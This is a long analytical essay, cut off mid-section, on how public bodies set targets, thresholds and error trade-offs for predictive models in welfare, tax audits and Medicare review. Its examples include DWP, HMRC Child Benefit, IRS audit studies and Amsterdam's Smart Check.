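# Competing Objectives and Human Review in Algorithmic Public-Sector Decisions

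## How a model and an official reach a decision together

Public bodies use statistical models to help decide whom to investigate, detain, support or pay. Such a model is a computer program that takes the recorded facts of a case and returns an estimate, such as the chance that a benefit claim contains an error. Judges consult these estimates before releasing or detaining defendants, child-protection workers when choosing which families to investigate, and welfare agencies when checking claims. Green (2022) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that an official typically makes the final decision, especially when the stakes are high. In this arrangement, called human-in-the-loop review, an official must consider the model's output before a decision takes effect.

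A public body usually has several goals, such as finding wrong payments and leaving honest claimants alone, and using a model requires it to set the trade-off between them in numbers. The body also wants its officials to catch the model's mistakes, but nobody can judge whether they do without first deciding what counts as a mistake. Whether an official's departure from the model's recommendation (an override) is a correction or an error can depend on which goals are used to judge it.

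### The chain of decision

A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 claims on its books. It is paying more than the rules allow on 700 of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

The process starts with legislators and ministers, who want the office to pay people exactly what the law entitles them to. A model cannot learn that goal directly, so the office's analysts train it to predict a target, which is a recorded outcome that stands in for the goal. If they chose "a past review found an overpayment", the model would pick out different people than if they chose "the office proved fraud". Neither target covers claimants whom the office underpays.

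The model then gives each claim a score that estimates how likely the target is in that case. Analysts also shape the score by deciding which past cases the model learns from and which facts about a claimant it may use. A manager sets the threshold, the score above which a claim gets a flag. The manager may base it on staffing alone. If the office has enough staff for 800 reviews, the manager chooses the threshold that yields 800 flags.

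A flag means that a claim should get closer scrutiny. It is not yet a decision. Britain's welfare ministry takes the same line in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* (2026), which announces that banks will flag accounts where a claimant may no longer meet the rules. A flag, the ministry writes there, does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing. (The banks use no model, only a check against eligibility rules.)

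Next an official opens the claim, gathers evidence and decides. She chooses how long to investigate, whom to call and what to believe. She also chooses what to record as her reasons, which limits what anyone can check afterwards. If the claimant appeals, another person decides whether to reconsider the whole case or only check whether the first official followed the procedure.

Someone must also decide whether the office learns from complaints and appeals. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps how these are handled for a welfare-eligibility tool in a Dutch city, drawing on eight participants from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups. A claimant can complain to the municipality, turn to the ombudsman, and in the end go to court. But the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, and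 the municipality gave no error figures in its own assessment of the tool because it judged errors too marginal to quantify. The researchers warn that the municipality may settle complaints one at a time and never notice a repeated fault. They inferred this risk from the structure they mapped and did not observe it happening.

### The four outcomes of a flag

At its threshold, the model flags 800 of the 10,000 claims. Of the flagged claims, 320 are wrong and 480 are correct, so the model misses 380 of the 700 wrong claims.

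| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 480 (false positives) | 800 |
| Not flagged | 380 (false negatives) | 8,820 | 9,200 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

A real office would know the top row once its staff had finished their reviews. It would have to guess at the second row unless it also reviewed a sample of the unflagged claims.

A false positive is a claim that gets a flag though nothing is wrong with it. A false negative is a wrong claim that the model leaves alone. Several rates describe these errors, and they differ in which group of claims the office divides by:

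- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags: 480 / 9,300, or about 5%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged claims that are correct: 480 / 800, or 60%.
- The false positive share counts the wrongly flagged claims against everyone: 480 / 10,000, or 4.8%.
- The share of wrong claims found is 320 / 700, or about 46%.

The same 480 people make up about 5% of claimants with correct claims and 60% of those flagged. The percentages differ so much because the base rate, the share of all claims that are wrong, is only 7%. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by about thirteen to one, so flagging even a small share of them accounts for most of the cases that reviewers receive. A minister can truthfully say that about 95% of honest claimants are not investigated, and a claimants' group can truthfully say that most of the people under investigation did nothing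 wrong. Even with a false discovery rate of 60%, the model does better than random selection. Of the 800 claims it flagged, 320 were wrong, compared with about 56 if the office had picked 800 at random.

Real figures can look much like these. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that an automated system at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had flagged as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. Officials had wrongly investigated more than 200,000 people and spent about £4.4m on checks that saved no money. In the pilot, two out of three high-risk cases that staff reviewed were receiving the wrong amount, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures. The false discovery rate therefore rose from about a third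 in the pilot to about two-thirds in use. Neither number is the false positive rate, which also depends on how many correct claims the system did not flag.

The table also shows the limit of reviewing only flagged claims. Officials can at best clear all 480 correct claims that were flagged, but they cannot catch the 380 wrong claims that were not flagged.

### Selecting, recommending and deciding

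The harm from a false positive depends on how the office uses the model. If the model only selects claims for scrutiny, 480 people go through a review they did not need. If it recommends an outcome, such as "stop payment", those 480 people keep their payments only if an official disagrees with the recommendation. If it decides alone, all 480 lose their money at once and must contest the decision to get it back.

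IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial in which a model only helps select claims for review, and staff always decide what follows. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Selection can still burden claimants. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, and it fears needless stress for people whose claims turn out to be correct. The 21% figure describes the review programme, not the model on trial. DWP also keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, so claimants may not learn why the department chose them.

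The Dutch tool Avola recommends outcomes using a rule engine, a program that applies written welfare law step by step, so it has no score and no threshold. Its caseworkers are nonetheless in the same position as those using a predictive model that recommends an outcome. De Troya and colleagues report that caseworkers have the final say, but that quality-assurance staff check whether their departures from the recommendation are justified. Staff do not seem to check decisions that follow the recommendation, which gives a busy caseworker a reason to agree with it.

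A flag can also end up working as a decision, even when nobody planned for a machine to decide alone. In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, matched Child Benefit records against airline data, without using a predictive score, to find claimants who had left the country. According to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, HMRC removed an early check of payroll records that it had used in its pilot, then suspended payments without warning. More than 8,000 of the people affected were eligible. Whatever part officials played, payments stopped before claimants had a chance to prove their eligibility. When HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to do so before any suspension, so a match again served as a flag.

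Some flags lead to help, as with a DWP model that identifies child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (2026). A false positive probably results in little more than an unneeded phone call, while a false negative may mean a family loses its income. An office facing those risks has good reason to prefer a looser threshold.

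### Why officials have discretion

It is hard to replace an official's judgement with fixed rules or a model, and *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) gives the classic account of why. Street-level bureaucrats are public workers, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who meet citizens face to face and hand out benefits or penalties. They have discretion, the authority to decide a case on its particulars instead of by a fixed rule. Lipsky argued that many of their situations are too complicated for any set of instructions, and that others call for a response to the person. People want the law to apply equally, but they also want a judge to notice what was unusual about one offence. Lipsky also gave a less flattering reason, which is that discretion supports the workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on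 the worker.

Writing more rules does not reliably reduce discretion. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so long and so often revised that staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest. Officials also work around limits they dislike. US Veterans Administration hospitals could not treat outpatients unless they were awaiting admission. Doctors classified many patients as awaiting admission, but few of them ever entered the hospital. When the administration began to allow outpatient care, the number of patients classified this way at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months. If a public body introduces a model to curb discretion, its staff may work around it in a similar way, for instance by entering the facts that yield the score they want.

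Street-level bureaucrats must treat everyone alike and also respond to the individual case. Green, following Lipsky, calls this an "essential paradox", since any move towards one duty is a move away from the other. Lipsky saw reformers alternate between the two, cutting discretion in one period and restoring it in the next. He also saw flaws in how workers use discretion. They have too many clients and too little time, so they cope by sorting people into types, at worst through favouritism and stereotypes. A model's score can easily become another such shortcut.

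Officials may also have a limited number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker in homelessness services whose default rule gives a scarce resource to the more vulnerable of two households. She may override the rule when the other household would gain more, but only *K* times over *T* periods. Her best strategy is to override when the gain today is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later. With two periods and one override left, that cut-off is her expected gain from having the override in the last period, counting cases where she would agree with the rule as zero.

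Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis, where they had to infer the default rule from past assignments. When places in one type of housing came free, caseworkers used more of their overrides to assign households to it. They overrode the rule most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though staffing and intake schedules could produce that pattern without any rationing. A caseworker who passes over the most vulnerable household for one that will benefit more has corrected the rule if the city's goal is to keep as many people as possible stably housed, but has broken it if the goal is to help the worst-off first.

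### What the model and the reviewer are each supposed to add

Public bodies use models for accuracy, consistency and savings. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict better than public servants, but also notably high error rates in tools that governments have used in policing, criminal justice and welfare. Consistency is the most likely of the three benefits, because a fixed model gives the same facts the same score whichever official is on duty, though it also repeats the same mistakes.

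Savings vary widely between models. DWP estimates that its child maintenance model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time employees, the National Audit Office reports. Another DWP model screens requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular one. It directly saved less than £5m in three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected after review, according to a letter to MPs quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* These figures are the department's own. The advances model was the only machine-learning model that DWP then had in live service at scale, according to *Social Security Benefits*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Western, 2025).

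Western also promised "meaningful human input", which is close to the phrase lawyers use when they test whether a review counts. In practice, public bodies expect reviewers to catch errors, such as a payslip entered twice. They also expect reviewers to use context, including private information, which is information the official has and the model does not. For example, a claimant may explain by telephone that she has moved in with her mother to nurse her. Finally, they expect reviewers to give reasons that a claimant can understand and dispute, which a score of 0.83 alone does not provide. An earlier ministerial answer from the Department for Work and Pensions described the safeguard in these terms, with caseworkers deciding on all the facts and individual circumstances of the claim.

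Reviewers can rely on a model too much or too little. Automation bias means following a system's advice despite evidence against it, or missing a problem because the system raised no alert. An official in the benefits office shows this bias when she stops a correct claim despite bank statements that support it, or passes an unflagged claim whose dates contradict each other. Algorithm aversion means giving a model's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. An official who shows it clears flagged claims on a hunch, so some of the 320 wrong ones are paid. Telling staff to trust the model more may reduce algorithm aversion but increase automation bias, and telling them to trust it less may do the reverse. A manager therefore needs to know which problem her staff have before she tells them either.

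## Choosing what to predict and how many cases to flag

Analysts decide what the office is looking for when they choose the target the model predicts, and managers decide how many claims to flag when they set the threshold. These choices can look purely technical, but they determine which of the office's goals takes priority when two conflict, usually before any official has opened a file. An official who later clears a flagged claim has corrected the model only if the office did not want to find that claim.

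Some of the best evidence on what to predict comes from US tax audits, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some taxpayers at random. Most audit records cover only people the agency already suspected, so nobody knows what audits of the others would have found. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes were observed. Random audits avoid it by providing a representative sample of returns and their true errors, which researchers can use to work out whom a selection rule would have picked and whom it would have missed.

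### Any error or the amount owed

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, trained models on three quarters of a set of about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. Some models predicted whether a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than $200, and others predicted the dollar amount of the understatement. The researchers then ranked the taxpayers in the remaining quarter, scaled the results up to the whole country and selected the top 0.644%, which was the average audit rate in those years, or about 1.1 million audits a year.

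| Target | Method | Tax found | Audits finding no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error over $200 | Older linear model | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Any error over $200 | Random forest | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Amount understated | Random forest | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Amount understated | Perfect knowledge | $29.40bn | 0% | $0.33bn |

The linear model approximates the method the IRS has historically used. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can pick up more complicated patterns. It predicted the yes-or-no target very well, since only 3.5% of its audits turned up nothing significant. But it found half as much tax as the linear model and selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes.

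A yes-or-no target favours returns whose errors are easy to predict. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts whether a return has an error ranks the first higher, while a model that predicts the dollar amount ranks the second higher, because its expected error is $8,000, compared with $450 for the first. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high-income returns are harder to predict, which would push those returns down a yes-or-no ranking. Yet in the random audits, misreporting became more common as income rose, and the top tenth of earners had the largest errors.

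The dollar target leads to more audits of honest taxpayers. Switching the random forest to this target raises the false discovery rate, the share of audits that find nothing, from 3.5% to 23.3%. On 1.125 million audits, about 262,000 would find nothing, up from 39,000. The IRS would find $7.2 billion more, or roughly $32,000 for each additional taxpayer it audited for nothing. Most finance ministries would probably accept that trade-off, but an agency whose main aim is to avoid auditing honest people could reasonably refuse it.

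Black and colleagues also kept the yes-or-no target and added a fairness constraint. When they trained the random forest to catch misreporters at the same rate in every income group, the tax found fell to $0.69 billion. Changing the target shifted audits towards high incomes and more than tripled the tax found.

That advantage depends on setting the budget as a number of audits. When the researchers instead set a budget of $125 million and picked the returns with the highest yield per dollar, nearly all the audits fell on lower-income taxpayers, whichever target the model used. An audit of a taxpayer in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by mail.

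Postal audits are cheap partly because the IRS can rule against taxpayers who don't reply. Black and colleagues cite research on postal audits of low earners, in which the IRS ruled against up to 75% of them because its letter came back undelivered or because they sent no reply or an inadequate one. A model trained on these results would learn, in part, to predict who fails to answer letters. The random audits are much more thorough, though they are known to miss some evasion by the rich. Child-protection agencies that train a model on removals to foster care have a similar problem, because their own decisions help produce the outcome being predicted.

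### Which errors count

The target also determines which kinds of error the office looks for. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They used two estimators that should give lower and upper bounds on the true gap in audit rates, and checked the assumptions behind them against records in which people had stated their own race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

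Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to someone who owes no tax. Software selects most audits of claimants and does not use race. To find out where the gap came from, Elzayn and colleagues took the random audits of claimants and simulated selection under two targets: the amount of refundable credits overclaimed, and the total tax underreported from any source, including hidden income. They kept the overall audit rate the same.

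| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the target changes. Some people who claim the credit run businesses and hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify. They owe the most, and they are disproportionately not Black. A model that predicts only overclaimed credits ranks them too low, because the credit has a maximum value and most of what they owe is tax on hidden income. It instead flags returns with mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 27% of Black claimants' returns contain such a mistake, compared with 16% of other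 claimants' returns. They think family structure is one likely reason, since a person cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if he helps support the child.

The IRS keeps its formula confidential, so the evidence that its target caused the gap is circumstantial, but it is good. Government documents describe the purpose of the main selection programme as finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits, and the simulated model with that target produced nearly the same gap as the real audits. The target explains only part of the gap, which would be 1.08 percentage points with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits but was 1.96 in the real audits. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that prediction errors account for some of the rest. For example, the birth certificates that the IRS uses to check eligibility more often lack the father's identity when a Black taxpayer claims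 the child.

The IRS has reasons to focus on tax credits. The White House budget office lists them as programmes at high risk of improper payments, and they are cheap to check. An audit of a credit claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Predicting total underreporting instead would raise the share of audits that involve substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but they accept that the IRS would probably have to do fewer audits at first. They also note that Congress does not require the agency to prioritise credits.

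The choice of what to predict affects whether an examiner's override counts as a mistake. Suppose the software flags a mother who has wrongly claimed a tax credit for her partner's child, and an examiner sets the case aside to pursue a builder who has hidden $60,000 of income. The examiner has overridden a correct recommendation if the target is overclaimed credits, but has corrected the model if the IRS wants to recover as much unpaid tax as possible.

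### Goals that never enter the target

The target leaves out some goals, which researchers call omitted payoffs. Elzayn and colleagues mention several that their simulations don't include, such as deterring cheating and sparing people who comply. Black and colleagues count the IRS's costs for an audit but not the taxpayer's time, stress and delayed refunds. A model can predict its target very well and still do badly on these goals, which accuracy figures don't measure.

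In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan use problems of this kind to make a general case against predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then making decisions about them on that basis. Its supporters promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The paper argues that these promises fail for reasons that recur across applications, and that such systems therefore lack legitimacy unless their developers can show otherwise.

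One of their reasons is that the target rarely matches what the public body cares about. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A council can predict which tenants will fall behind with rent without knowing whether a visit, a loan or a threat would help. They also argue that individuals' lives are hard to predict, that the people a model is used on differ from those in its training data, and that people change their behaviour once they know which factors a model uses. They think technical fixes cannot resolve unfairness between groups, and that a proper right to contest decisions uses up much of the money the model was supposed to save.

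Objections to a model's target should be weighed against what the public body would do instead. An agency that can audit fewer than one return in a hundred has to choose which ones. Examiners who choose by experience also have a target and leave goals out, but nobody has written down the target or the omissions. Random selection avoids choosing a target and treats everyone alike, but in the benefits office it would find far fewer wrong claims than the model does. The tax studies also suggest that a public body can correct a bad target once someone has measured its effects, which is much harder to do with the habits of several thousand examiners.

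The reply works better for tax than for many other uses. An audit model estimates something that is already true and that an examiner can check, and its estimates can be tested against random audits. A model that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime has neither advantage. Even for tax, the best model in the table found only about a third of what could have been found with perfect knowledge. The objection about mismatched targets also still partly holds, because the IRS used its target for years before outside researchers with rare access to its data worked out the effect on Black claimants.

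### Turning a cost ratio into a threshold

Once the office has chosen what to predict, it must decide how high a score justifies a flag. The answer depends on the cost ratio, *R*, which is the number of needless investigations that the office considers as harmful as one missed case.

Take a claim with score *s*, and count the harm of one needless investigation as 1. If the office flags the claim, there is a chance of 1 − *s* that nothing is wrong, so the expected harm is 1 − *s*. If the office leaves the claim alone, there is a chance *s* that it misses a wrong claim, so the expected harm is *s* × *R*. Flagging is better when *sR* > 1 − *s*, which rearranges to:

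*s* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

An office that considers the two errors equally bad (*R* = 1) should flag claims that score above 0.5. With *R* = 4 the threshold falls to 0.2, and with *R* = 19 it falls to 0.05. The rule assumes that scores are calibrated probabilities, so that one in five claims with a score of 0.2 is wrong. It also assumes that an investigation finds the truth, that every missed case does the same harm, and that the office has enough staff to review everything it flags. If some missed cases are much larger than others, *R* should vary with the amount at stake, which is again a reason to predict dollars.

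In the benefits office, the manager could loosen the threshold so that the model flags 2,000 claims instead of 800.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 800 | 2,000 | +1,200 |
| Wrong claims found | 320 | 500 | +180 |
| Needless investigations | 480 | 1,500 | +1,020 |
| Wrong claims missed | 380 | 200 | −180 |

The office finds 180 more wrong claims but carries out 1,020 more needless investigations. The change is worthwhile only if one missed claim is worse than 1,020 / 180 needless investigations, so *R* must exceed about 5.7. The threshold rule gives the same answer, because 15% of the 1,200 extra claims are wrong and 1 / (1 + 5.67) is 0.15.

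The average across all flagged claims can make the looser threshold look better than it is, because the first 800 claims pull that average up. Under the looser threshold, 25% of all flagged claims are wrong, or one for every three needless investigations, which might seem worthwhile to a manager with an *R* of 4. But by her own valuation, flagging the extra 1,200 claims prevents 180 × 4 = 720 units of harm and causes 1,020. She should keep the strict threshold or try one in between, since the extra claims most likely to be wrong may still be worth a review.

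The value of *R* depends heavily on whose costs the office includes. The needless housing benefit checks described earlier cost around £22 each. Suppose a missed wrong claim loses the office £1,000. If the office counts only staff time as the cost of a needless check, *R* is about 45 and the office should flag anyone with a score above roughly 2%. If it also counts the claimant's worry and lost time, valued at £200, *R* drops to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%. The £1,000 and £200 figures are invented for illustration.

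### When staffing sets the threshold

Few public bodies publish a value for *R*. More often, the manager flags as many cases as her investigators can handle. That choice still implies a value of *R*, which an outsider can calculate. If the last claim flagged has a score of *t*, the office is acting as though *R* were (1 − *t*) / *t*. For example, if that score is 0.25, the office is treating one missed claim as equal to three needless investigations. If the office loses half its staff and the last claim flagged now scores 0.4, the implied ratio drops to 1.5, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much harm either error does.

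A manager may believe that *R* is 20 but lack the staff to act on it. Her threshold then reflects a shortage rather than her own value judgement, and the decision moves to whoever sets her budget. That person can roughly estimate the value of another investigator from the difference between the threshold she wants and the one her staff can handle. In practice, the people who set budgets seldom see the question in that form. Black and colleagues report that budget cuts halved the overall US audit rate between 2010 and 2016, from 1% to 0.5%. For people earning $1 million to $5 million, it fell from about 8% to 2.2%. The IRS had lost a larger share of the examiners who do audits in person than of those who do them by post, so the shortage also changed whom it audited.

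Spare capacity and political pressure can push the threshold down instead. The benchmark for DWP's Universal Credit trial is the existing review programme, in which 21% of reviews find a payment error. At that rate, the department carries out about 3.8 needless reviews for each error it finds, so the programme as a whole makes sense only if *R* is at least 3.8, and its least productive reviews make sense only if *R* is higher.

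A better model could let DWP find the same number of errors with fewer reviews, or more errors with the same number of reviews. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee is pressing for more errors to be found. Its report *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026) notes that overpayments fell from 3.6% of benefit spending to 3.3%, or £9.5bn, and calls the department's 2.8% target unambitious. An overpayment rate does not count needless reviews, so a department that concentrates on lowering it has little reason to spare claimants from them.

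### Child Benefit and the missing payroll check

HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions, described earlier, show what can happen when staffing alters the error rate and nobody reconsiders the harm. The data matching had no threshold in the strict sense, but the matching rule and the checks that followed it served the same purpose.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the full rollout differed from the pilot. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 cases and suspended payments immediately. It judged 61% of the cases ineligible and took this high rate as confirmation that immediate suspension was justified.

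HMRC planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work for the rollout, but they were not available in time. It hired temporary staff instead, decided that the payroll check was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The matches also covered absences over the past five years instead of 12 months. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. HMRC kept suspending payments immediately, although it had removed the check that helped produce the 61%.

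HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of these claimants were ineligible and that 59%, or about 14,000, either proved their eligibility or passed the payroll check when HMRC brought it back. *HMRC warning* (Laleye, 2025) cites a minister's written answer that put the number of eligible claimants at 14,994 by the end of November. The Big Issue's *HMRC mistakenly strips 17,000 parents of their child benefit* reports that HMRC's chief executive told MPs in January 2026 that the number was 17,048, or 71%. The figure of more than 8,000 given earlier probably leaves out people whom the payroll check cleared. The National Audit Office's estimate looks most reliable because HMRC had finished 99% of the cases when it was made.

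The choice of target matters here too. In January HMRC had found fraud in 5% of cases, according to the Big Issue, but it eventually ruled 38% ineligible. Timing may explain part of the difference, but a claimant can also be ineligible because of an honest mistake. HMRC also stopped paying people who did not reply, and most families in the rollout probably received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, so some of the 38% may have been eligible people who gave up.

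The rollout stopped payments to about 1.6 eligible families for each ineligible one, compared with roughly 0.6 in the pilot. The National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Even so, the rollout was defensible only if HMRC thought that paying one ineligible family was worse than cutting off about 1.6 eligible ones, and there is no sign that anyone considered whether it was. HMRC staff made the changes at an operational level, no single senior official was responsible, and the cross-government board that had approved the data sharing had no remit over what HMRC did with the matches.

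HMRC's main measure of success was the amount of fraud and error prevented for every £1 spent. It expected to prevent £14, while the Cabinet Office and Treasury usually look for £3. This ratio does not include the income a family loses. HMRC did consider claimants in its equality assessment. It expected the administrative burden on them to be small, and thought this was better than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. That comparison was reasonable for a letter asking for evidence, but much less reasonable for one telling parents that their money had stopped.

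When HMRC relaunched the scheme, it restored the early payroll check and gave claimants a month's notice. The check reduces the number of false positives, and the notice makes each one less harmful, which raises *R* and so lets HMRC justify investigating weaker matches. The relaunch began with 50 new cases a week, and HMRC has since told Parliament that the scheme has moved to a controlled version of normal operation.

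### Paying contractors for refusals

A public body can also hand the trade-off to a contractor through the terms of payment. In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, began a six-year experiment called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, private companies use artificial intelligence and clinical staff to decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill afterwards.

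The companies' pay depends on what they refuse, as the press has reported. Under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, a company can earn 25% of the average spending that a refusal avoids, but it earns nothing for an approval. CMS first subtracts a discount for refusals that would have happened anyway, and it adjusts the payment for quality. If a treatment typically costs Medicare $4,000 and the discount is 10%, one refusal would earn the company $900 before the quality adjustment.

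In the benefits office, a needless investigation counted as harm because the manager chose to count it. A company in WISeR bears the cost of a wrong refusal only if somebody challenges it or CMS discovers it, so the company's cost ratio may be quite different from the one patients or the public would choose. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards meant to close that gap. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician acting for the company, and the company pays for each further review. The company is not paid for a refusal it reverses on resubmission, and CMS can take back the payment for a refusal that is overturned on appeal. CMS also audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccuracy or delay, and can expel a company.

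These are serious safeguards, but several depend on the doctor persisting. The company can still be paid for a refusal if the doctor gives up, or if she resubmits after more than 120 days, because the guide then treats her request as a new one. The reviewing clinicians also work for the companies, according to CMS's fact sheet for doctors. And although a doctor can become exempt from review by getting at least 90% of her requests approved, the company can then earn nothing from her requests. None of this proves that the companies refuse valid requests. But CMS's own audits do not depend on anyone complaining, so they are probably the most important safeguard. To judge them, an outsider would need to know how many refusals CMS checks and how many it finds to be wrong.

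### What a public body has to publish

Outsiders need to know what trade-off a public body made before they can challenge it. The body should at least publish an exact definition of the target, including what counts as an error, how large it must be, and whether a failure to reply counts as one. "Risk of non-compliance" is too vague, since it covers both of the targets that Elzayn and colleagues compared. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions that developers should answer and document about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. The public body should also publish the main alternative it rejected and who would have been selected under it, because a definition alone would not have shown that the IRS's target led to more audits of Black claimants.

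The agency should then state the threshold and the cost ratio or, if staffing determined the threshold, the ratio it implies. The National Audit Office similarly recommended that HMRC spell out how much risk it is willing to accept, though it asked only that staff understand this level. A named official should sign off on the figures, and do so again whenever a change in staffing, data or checks alters the number of people wrongly affected. If a contractor does the work, the same document should include the payment formula. People can criticise WISeR in detail because CMS has published its formula.

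The public body also has to publish how many cases it rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left unflagged and wrongly left unflagged, along with how the wrongly flagged people were affected and for how long. To estimate how many cases it missed, it has to review a random sample of unflagged ones. These reviews burden people nobody suspects, so the sample should be no larger than necessary.

Public bodies often reply that openness would help people cheat. The IRS withholds details of its selection methods so that taxpayers cannot adjust their returns to avoid an audit, and DWP gives a similar reason for keeping some of its criteria secret. This is a good reason to withhold the individual facts that raise a score, but a much weaker reason to withhold what the model predicts or how many needless reviews the office accepts for each case it finds. A claimant who learns that the office accepts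 six needless reviews to find one overpayment cannot use that to hide income, but she can ask her MP whether six is too many.

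## Deciding which errors to equalise between groups

An MP who accepts six needless reviews for each overpayment found may still object if most of those reviews fall on one group of claimants. To share its errors fairly, a public body has to decide which errors to compare and what to divide them by, and a model that looks fair on one measure can look unfair on another. Amsterdam ran into this problem with a welfare model it had worked hard to make fair. The case is unusually well documented. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are comparatively rare. Amsterdam gave journalists its model, ran their tests on its own records and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

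### What Amsterdam wanted and what it built

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures a city adviser supplied for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening.

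The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found four aims in Amsterdam's internal documents: to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than the city's caseworkers. The city also worried about debt, because people who receive too much benefit have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that keeping people out of debt mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

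The city's analysts chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a case, so that staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The analysts left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

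In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city told the public that one enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and someone from another department would decide.

### One model, several answers

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The last two rows of the table follow from the first four.

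| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate (derived) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| Detection rate (derived) | 44.4% | 59.2% |

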